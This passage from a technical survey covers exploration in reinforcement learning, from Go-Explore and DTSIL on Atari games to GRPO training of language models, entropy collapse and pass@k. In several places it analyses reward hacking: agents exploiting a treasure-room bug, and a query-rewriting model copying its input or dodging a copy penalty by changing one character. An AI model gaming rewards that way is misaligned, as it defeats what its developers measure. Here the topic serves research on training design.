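But the same rule can recreate the trap in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose two routes end in the same place, one with two keys in hand and the other with both spent on doors. The second has the higher score, so it replaces the first if the cells don't record keys. The archive then loses a promising start towards the treasure room.

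Ecoffet and colleagues also tested hand-made cells, which prevent this. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, they described a state by its level, room and position and by the keys the character held. They also made the algorithm return more often to states with more keys. For a cell whose left and right neighbours are already in the archive, the probability of selection in the 2020 version is proportional to

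$$0.1^{\,L-l}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{C+1}}+k\right),$$

where $C$ counts earlier visits, $l$ is the cell's level and $L$ is the highest level reached so far. The bonus $k$ is 1 for the cell with the most keys at that location and 0 for the rest. After 99 visits, a cell with the bonus is 11 times as likely to come up as one without it. A designer who had seen the trap could hardly have written a more direct remedy.

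The routes found are fixed lists of actions, which fail as soon as the game varies. A second phase trains a policy on them with the backward algorithm. The agent starts near the end of a route and trains with PPO until it scores at least as well as the route did from there. The starting point then moves back a little, and the process repeats until the policy can play from the beginning. As in the nine-cell corridor with scattered starts, the agent learns the last steps first. In 2019, the method worked in 40 per cent of attempts with a single route and in all five attempts with ten routes from different runs.

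Both this phase and the final tests use sticky actions, a standard way of making Atari games less predictable. At each step, the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

### Scores with and without resets

Go-Explore can also work without restoring the emulator. In policy-based Go-Explore, a policy trained with PPO follows the stored route back to the chosen cell. Its goal is always the next cell on the route, and it receives a reward of 1 for each goal it reaches and 3 for the last. To make the agent less likely to stray from the route, the algorithm adds extra randomness only when the agent is late reaching a goal. It divides the policy's logits by $1+(0.01d)^2$, where $d$ is the number of steps the agent is late. With two possible actions, a delay of 100 steps lowers a 99 per cent preference for one of them to 91 per cent.

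After returning to a stored cell, the agent takes random actions half the time and otherwise uses its policy to try to reach other cells. Using the policy led to about four times as many new cells as random actions did. An agent that has learned to cross one obstacle can reuse that skill, whereas random actions have to succeed by luck every time.

| Version of Go-Explore (2020) | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
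|---|---|---|
| Resets, shrunken screens as cells | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Resets, hand-made cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Return by policy, hand-made cells | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human player | 4,753 | 6,463 |

The best earlier results with sticky actions were 11,618 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 0 in *Pitfall*. The highest score in the table exceeds the human record of 1.2 million.

Resets can favor routes that depend on luck, a weakness Ecoffet and colleagues call the busy-highway problem. A robot that can save its progress after every lucky step will eventually cross a busy road. That route is shorter than the one over a bridge, so it replaces the safe route in the archive, even though no policy could reliably repeat it. A policy that has to make the whole journey each time would seldom get across the road and would be more likely to learn the bridge route. The problem did not seriously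 affect the Atari results.

Thorough exploration also exposes bugs in the game. In 2019, 57 of 100 runs without hand-made cells finished the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring route used a bug that lets the player stay in the treasure room and collect gems indefinitely. This is a case of misspecified reward, and the researchers discarded such routes before training.

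### DTSIL and the Apple-Gold room

DTSIL (diverse trajectory-conditioned self-imitation learning) returns to stored states without resets. Yijie Guo and colleagues described it in a 2019 paper, which they revised in 2020. Its buffer has one entry for each kind of state the agent has reached. Each entry contains a short summary of the state, the best trajectory that ends there and the number of visits $n$. Unlike self-imitation methods that keep only high-reward episodes, DTSIL also keeps low-scoring trajectories if they lead somewhere different.

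At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks a stored state. In exploration mode, it picks each state with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of visits, so a state with 4 visits is ten times as likely to be picked as one with 400. In exploitation mode, it picks from the states with the highest total reward. It uses exploitation mode more often as training goes on.

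The policy takes the whole stored trajectory as input, represented as a sequence of state summaries. An attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each part of a sequence, picks out the states that matter for the next action. In the Apple-Gold room, these were usually a few steps ahead of the agent. Whenever the agent reaches one of the next few states on the trajectory, it receives the game's own reward plus 0.1. At all other steps, it receives 0. After the trajectory ends, the agent explores at random.

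Giving the agent zero reward away from the stored trajectory partly protects it from deceptive rewards, because neither an apple nor a penalty off that trajectory affects the learning signal.

The Apple-Gold room is a grid maze with two apples worth 1 point each and gold worth 10. Each step on rock subtracts 0.05 points. The agent starts at a random square in the lower left. The best total is about 8.5, which implies that the agent takes at least 30 steps on rock to reach the gold. Much like *Pitfall*, the room combines a near goal with a string of small penalties.

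Guo and colleagues report that DTSIL came close to this best total, whereas PPO averaged 2 points with self-imitation and 4 with a count-based bonus.

The Atari experiments compared DTSIL plus a count-based bonus with PPO using the same kind of bonus. Both methods read the character's location from the console's memory and trained for 3.2 billion frames.

| Game | DTSIL with bonus | PPO with bonus |
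|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 22,616 | 12,338 |
| Pitfall | 12,446 | 0 |
| Venture | 2,011 | 1,817 |

Early in training, DTSIL scored lower than PPO in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it was practising many different routes instead of maximising points. It later completed the first level and scored more than 20,000 points.

Ecoffet and colleagues report that policy-based Go-Explore outscored DTSIL by about 18,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 6,000 in *Pitfall* after the same number of frames. They add that DTSIL had the easier task because its tests lacked sticky actions. However, the revised DTSIL paper states that its games had sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the 2019 version, so the two statements may refer to different experiments.

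### Do diverse trajectories free the agent?

Guo and colleagues credit DTSIL's success to the diversity of the trajectories in its buffer. The comparison with self-imitation supports this only in part, because DTSIL also gives the stored trajectories to the policy as input and ignores rewards away from the route. A stricter test would let only high-reward trajectories into the buffer and leave the rest of DTSIL unchanged.

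One control in the DTSIL experiments shows that an agent needs a reliable way back to its stored states as well as a diverse buffer. The control stored and selected trajectories as DTSIL does, but then repeated the recorded actions. It did poorly in the Apple-Gold room, where each episode starts from a different square, and in the Atari games, where sticky actions disrupt the timing. If a route contains 20 changes of action and each has a one-in-four chance of coming late, only about one replay in 315 goes exactly as recorded.

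A large archive is not necessary either, at least when resets are available. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes a search called GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty), which runs groups of simulated players in parallel. Each player acts at random for up to about 20 steps at a time. Players that die restart from the state of the best survivor in their group, and occasionally the whole group moves to that state. The best survivor is the one with the highest score, and RND's prediction error breaks ties in favour of less familiar states.

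The routes GowU found in *Montezuma's Revenge* averaged 98,249 points, even though it ranks players by score first, which seems likely to make them spend keys too early. DTSIL had finished the first level with just over 20,000 points, so GowU got past the last doors without keeping a separate route to every kind of state. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed GowU's novelty measure, exploration failed. Go-Explore, DTSIL and GowU all direct the agent to little-explored states and let it continue from there, and a diverse archive is one source of such states.

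The cleanest evidence that stored routes help comes from comparing DTSIL with PPO in the Atari games. Neither agent could reset the game to a saved state, and both had the same location data, kind of bonus and number of frames. DTSIL scored nearly twice as much as PPO in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and in *Pitfall* it scored thousands of points while PPO scored none. However, the comparison used only three runs per game, and their scores varied widely because a single lucky discovery can be worth thousands of points.

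Much of Go-Explore's highest scores came from grouping states into hand-made cells. With resets in both cases, the 2020 version scored about 40 times as much with these cells as without them in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 15 times as much in *Pitfall*, although the rule favouring keys also contributed in the first game. In 2019, Go-Explore with shrunken screens found only 22 of *Pitfall*'s 255 rooms and no treasure, partly because many different places in the game look almost the same. With hand-made cells, it visited all 255.

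But good groupings alone do not free an agent. PPO had the character's exact location in *Pitfall* and still scored 0. On the robot task, it never found a reward, though its bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore. DTSIL also passed 20,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* when it learned its state summaries from the screen instead of reading the location from memory.

Resets make the search much more efficient. With hand-made cells, Go-Explore scored about 18 times as much with resets as without them in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and 5 times as much in *Pitfall*. Part of the gap in *Montezuma's Revenge* arose because the policy-based version, which does not use resets, ended each game at the first death to avoid a bug that stops a player on the last life from reaching the next level. That version still far outscored earlier agents in both games, so escaping these traps does not require resets.

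In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method matters more than the number of frames. Agent57, a system that trains a range of policies from cautious to highly exploratory, averaged 9,352 points after 100 billion frames, without sticky actions. Go-Explore with shrunken screens scored 43,791 using about 30 billion frames for each final policy, including the exploration runs that supplied its routes. In *Pitfall*, Agent57 scored higher, with 18,756 points to Go-Explore's 6,954.

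### The two games in 2025 and 2026

Agents that can reset to stored states no longer need hand-made cells to do well. With sticky actions, policies trained on GowU's routes averaged 196,312 in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 101,972 in *Pitfall*. The *Pitfall* score is close to the maximum and almost equals Go-Explore's result with hand-made cells. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Go-Explore with hand-made cells still scores nearly nine times as high.

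GowU relies on some rules written for these games. During exploration, it treats any loss of points in *Pitfall* as a death, so it abandons a route at the first collision and avoids the trade-off between small losses and a distant treasure. Mhammedi and Cohan also turned off the timer in *Pitfall* during exploration and blocked a newly discovered bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *TopoExplore* (2026) keeps the older aids, reading its cells from the console's memory and using Go-Explore's selection weights, including the one for keys, to compare the two methods under identical settings.

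Agents that cannot reset to a stored state remain far behind those that can. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns options, which are multi-step skills it can select with a single decision. Making fewer decisions should reduce derailment. If each decision has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and any wrong decision causes failure, an agent that needs five decisions to reach the first key succeeds in 77 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 per cent for an agent that needs 70. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Wayfarer outscored three other leading agents but did not beat the human reference score.

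None of the four agents achieved a positive score in *Pitfall* within 200 million frames, a sixteenth of DTSIL's budget. A fifth of the way through training, Wayfarer had already learned options for crossing a deadly pool and getting over holes in the ground, but being able to move through the game safely was not enough to find a treasure.

Bonus methods have also improved. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards the agent for progress in learning to predict the game rather than for its prediction error. Its agent began earning reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, whereas RND needed 50 million. With sticky actions, the strongest bonus method in Mhammedi and Cohan's comparison scored roughly 14,500 there and 16,200 in *Pitfall*, well below GowU.

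*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a language model to help discover skills, but tests the method only in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the maximum score is 400 points. An agent there never has to choose between using a key on a nearby door and saving it for the last doors, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method avoids that trap.

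*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) replaces Go-Explore's hand-written rules with a language model. The model picks the most promising state to return to from a numbered list of stored states, chooses the exploratory actions, and judges whether each new state is interesting enough to store. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, such a model could replace the key bonus by ranking two unused keys above two opened doors. However, if its training data included guides to the game, a good choice might reflect memory more than an ability to judge unfamiliar states.

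A language model could also reject a state that looks useless but lies on the only route to the large reward. The original Go-Explore guards against this by giving every stored cell some chance of selection.

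## Language models that settle for an easy reward

Language models can also settle for a small reward when developers train them by policy gradient. Developers usually train them on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as solving math problems with known solutions or writing code that must pass tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model reads a question, writes its reasoning and an answer, and typically receives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

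### Text as a series of actions

An action here is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of one. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and the episode ends when the answer ends. The model explores mainly by drawing each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature makes those probabilities more or less even. As in the corridor, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026).

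*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as the dominant algorithm for such tasks. GRPO builds on PPO but replaces the critic with a comparison between answers. For each question, it samples a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and gives every token in answer $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

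If one of 16 answers is correct, its advantage is +3.87, and each wrong answer's is −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When the model has a 1 per cent chance of answering correctly, 85 per cent of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, so a hard question is like a task with a sparse reward.

### Copying the query

In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a trap in query rewriting, where a model rewords a user's query so that a search engine finds better documents. The reward is NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. When the team reproduced earlier training methods, the model learned to return the query unchanged.

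Copying the original query was a safe choice because rewrites by the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, earned less reward on average. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the original queries scored 0.663 and Qwen3-4B's rewrites scored 0.637. But better rewrites were possible, since the larger model GPT-4.1 scored 0.712 on the same task.

GRPO can reinforce copying even when the model samples a better rewrite. Suppose the original query scores 0.8, and the model produces two copies, five rewrites that score 0.6 and one that scores 0.9. The average is about 0.69. Each copy scores 0.11 above the average and the best rewrite scores 0.21 above it, so before rescaling, the two copies together receive slightly more reinforcement than the best rewrite. Both copies also reinforce the same wording, whereas good rewrites differ between queries.

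Teng Wang and colleagues suggest two further causes. The prompt in an earlier method told the model to keep the query if it could not improve it. Many search engines had also been trained on these benchmarks, so even a sensible rewording could lower the score.

The team tried two remedies. They rewrote the prompt to encourage the model to explore five strategies, such as adding context, identifying ambiguous names and splitting up complex questions. They also subtracted a fixed penalty $p$ from the reward whenever the output was identical to the input.

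| Training condition on HotpotQA | NDCG@10 | Share of queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows the query to stay unchanged | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages exploration | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Same prompt with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt accounts for the whole improvement. The penalty removed nearly all the remaining copies but did not raise the score, perhaps because some queries were already as good as they could be. The ablation did not test the old prompt with the penalty, so the penalty may still be useful where a prompt alone fails. The paper gives the penalty as 0.05 in its text and 0.02 in the ablation. Only the larger value would outweigh the initial difference of 0.027 between copying and rewriting.

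The paper describes copying as reward hacking, but it better fits the definition of a deceptive reward problem. The reward measures what the designers want, and rewriting well earns more than copying. The penalty for copying makes the reward slightly wrong, because the model loses reward for leaving a good query unchanged. The model can also easily evade the penalty by changing a single character.

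### Falling entropy

A model that concentrates on answers that already work becomes less likely to try others. Researchers track this by measuring policy entropy, the average randomness of the model's token choices. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models from four families and found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless they intervened. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gains, according to a summary of the study.

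Entropy changes according to which tokens the updates favour. If $\Delta z(a)$ is the change in the logit of token $a$, then for a small update

$$\Delta H \approx -\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a|s),\,\Delta z(a)\big).$$

Policy gradient training raises the logits of tokens with high advantages. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the common token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02, while raising the rare token's logit by the same amount increases it by about 0.02. Entropy therefore falls when the model's most probable tokens also have high advantages, which is usually the case in a pretrained model.

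Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between test score $R$ and entropy $H$ with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

which implies a ceiling of $b-a$ when the entropy reaches zero. The formula describes training without measures to preserve entropy, so it does not limit what other methods can achieve. The team's own remedies restrict updates on the small share of tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov drops some of these tokens from the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities.

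verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's guide to running the code, gives average scores over seven mathematics tests. With a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 38.6, Clip-Cov 40.4 and KL-Cov 40.6. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 45.8, 50.3 and 52.2. Loosening PPO's upper clipping limit, a simpler way to let rare tokens grow, gave 38.8 and 47.2.

Training choices also affect how fast entropy falls. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that entropy fell faster with more updates on each batch of answers, and that a faster fall generally went with worse test results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also identifies the clipping limit and the diversity of the training questions as causes.

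But more entropy does not reliably mean better reasoning. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) compared several methods and found that their scores did not follow their entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training but still answered 71.0 per cent of the MATH500 test questions correctly with a 7-billion-parameter model. A Clip-Cov run fell from 60.8 per cent to 0.2 per cent between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. With nearly every attempt failing, the model no longer reached even the easy reward, and the groups of attempts gave it little signal from which to recover.

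### The pass@k dispute

Falling entropy would matter less if the model were giving up only wrong answers. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one question, they sample $n \ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over all questions. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ would all be wrong.

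Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves one question in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. If training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. One experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics questions.

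| Training steps | Pass@1, training questions | Pass@256, training questions | Pass@1, test questions | Pass@256, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on test questions came in the first 150 steps, before most of the narrowing. Each step used 128 questions, so by step 450 the model had trained on each training question about 29 times. Some of the narrowing may come from training too long on too few questions.

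Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the untrained model solved 23 of 30 questions at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lower entropy only partly explained the gap, because the trained model still solved fewer questions at high $k$ (the number of attempts per question) when its temperature was raised to match the original's entropy. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, raised pass@k, the share of questions solved at least once in $k$ attempts, across the tested values of $k$.

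One objection is that a high $k$ rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if its reasoning is correct too, and finds that training then helps at every $k$ up to 1,024. But guessing cannot explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues also saw it in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME questions each model solved. They found valid reasoning from the untrained model on five of six questions, and from the trained model on four of six.

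Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained models for much longer and report higher pass@k over a wide range of $k$, including on tasks where the original model failed however many attempts it made. In *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, NVIDIA describes a later version that trained for over 3,000 steps across five domains and periodically reset the reference model that limits how far the policy can drift. Progress eventually stalled, and NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* instead samples many more answers per question.

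These results are compatible. Narrowing is common in short runs on a few types of question, but it is not an inherent limit of reinforcement learning. Outside help can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds questions at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher, then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

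### Bonuses for rare answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, studied how a loss of variety in a model's answers spreads during training. A question the model has never solved provides no signal for GRPO to learn from, because all its rewards are zero. Yet the model gave fewer different answers to these questions than it had before GRPO training, in the same number of attempts. All questions share the same network, so becoming more certain on solved questions also made the model more certain on unsolved ones.

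Song and colleagues counted final answers and used the usual bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. Counting whole texts would be useless because almost every text is new, but the models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average.

The team excluded the final answer's tokens from the update so that the model could not earn the bonus just by attaching a different number to the same reasoning.

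This bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it led the model to repeat answers that had already proved wrong. In a maze, an agent may need to cross an unrewarding square again to reach what lies beyond it, but nothing follows a wrong final answer. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus becomes negative once an answer has appeared more than four times. This version generally improved test results at every $k$ they measured, up to 32, on both Llama and Qwen models.

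A second method penalised repeated answers within the current group, regardless of the model's earlier answers. On unsolved questions, the model produced an average of 5.39 different answers in eight attempts, compared with 4.81 under GRPO. It solved fewer training questions than it did with the historical count, but its answers were more varied at the end of training.

The team also trained a Llama model on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 initial attempts. The bonuses helped it solve more of them than GRPO did, but none of the methods meaningfully improved its performance on the test questions. A model can find a rare correct answer without learning a method that works on other questions.

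### A separate model for exploring

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) applied random network distillation (RND), the prediction-error bonus from the Atari experiments, to a language model's internal representation of its answers. They gave the bonus only for correct answers, because otherwise the model could earn it by writing novel nonsense.

The method, ExpDis, trains one or more explorer models with the bonus. It keeps the shortest valid solution to each problem, up to 500 solutions per round, and trains a separate student model on them. The student is then trained by reinforcement learning with the correctness reward alone. As in Go-Explore, a search phase finds successful trajectories and a later phase turns them into a reliable policy. The baseline, DAPO, is a version of GRPO that loosens the upper clipping limit and avoids groups in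 which all answers earn the same reward.

The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
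| ExpDis | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

Adding the bonus directly to DAPO slightly lowered its scores. It also made the model score lower on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions than it had before training. The mathematics reward does not measure this damage. Maze agents do not have this problem because they have no general knowledge to lose. Punjwani and Goldblum gave ExpDis the same 300 reinforcement-learning updates as DAPO, divided between explorers and students, so its advantage does not come from extra reinforcement-learning updates.

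ExpDis needed both the filter and the student's further reinforcement learning to outperform DAPO. On AIME 2024, one round of ExpDis with Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.8 per cent, compared with 50.1 for DAPO. Removing either component reduced the score to about 49.8.

Plain DAPO raised pass@64 on all three models, which is further evidence that training need not narrow what a model can solve. However, these runs were short, and in Yue and colleagues' experiments the untrained model sometimes overtook the trained one only at $k$ above 64.

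### Repeating successes and branching from them

GRPO also tends to neglect rare solutions. A correct method that the model uses in 1 per cent of its answers appears in only 15 per cent of groups of 16, while a common method benefits from almost every update. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) gives more credit to correct answers that the model considered unlikely. Like Mei and Osband's weighting by surprisal, this approach can reinforce a rare solution only after the model samples it. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that entropy bonuses and looser clipping have the same limitation, and warns that more randomness often produces incoherent text.

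Self-imitation lets a model learn from a rare success more than once. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) adapts it to language-model agents, which act over several steps. Its method, SPEAR, keeps up to 2,048 good trajectories in a buffer and recalculates their advantages as the agent improves. Before rescaling, a trajectory that earned 1 point when the average was 0.2 has an advantage of 0.8, which falls to 0.1 if the average rises to 0.9. Oh and colleagues' original method similarly uses the critic to reduce the influence of old successes. SPEAR also uses entropy regularisation and an intrinsic reward, partly to stop the agent from committing to a strategy too early.

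Branching applies Go-Explore's idea of returning before exploring. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) finds positions in an answer where the model was most uncertain about the next token, keeps the text up to one of them, and samples several continuations from there. If a solution needs ten correct decisions, each with a 50% chance, as in the nine-cell corridor, continuing from halfway through a correct attempt raises the chance of success from one in 1,024 to one in 32.

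This kind of reset is easy with text, because the question and the retained words restore the state exactly. An agent that operates websites or other software may not be able to undo its actions so easily. Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to where to branch. A model may assign similar probabilities to two phrasings of the same step, or a high probability to a step that is wrong.

### How far the comparison with near and far goals holds

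Copying a query closely resembles settling for the apple in the maze, but the comparison is weaker for questions marked simply right or wrong. Once a model has a correct solution to such a question, a different one earns no more reward, so the model loses nothing on that question by abandoning the alternative. It loses reward on other questions that require the abandoned method. The easy questions then act as near goals and the hard ones as far goals, but a model does not have to give up one to reach the other. They compete only because they share a network and a limited amount of training.

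A pretrained model also starts with knowledge that an untrained maze agent lacks. Random tokens would almost never form a correct proof, but Qwen2.5-7B solved about 10 per cent of the questions in the GRPO experiment on its first attempt, before any reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues note that this prior knowledge makes rewards much easier to find but can also confine the search to familiar kinds of solution. SAGE's new prompt could stop the model from copying because the model was already able to follow instructions about rewriting. No comparable instruction would help an untrained PPO agent in a maze.

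Many easy rewards in language-model training are misspecified rather than deceptive. If a checker grades only the final answer, a lucky guess with faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a valid proof. Checking the reasoning would fix this, but more exploration would not.
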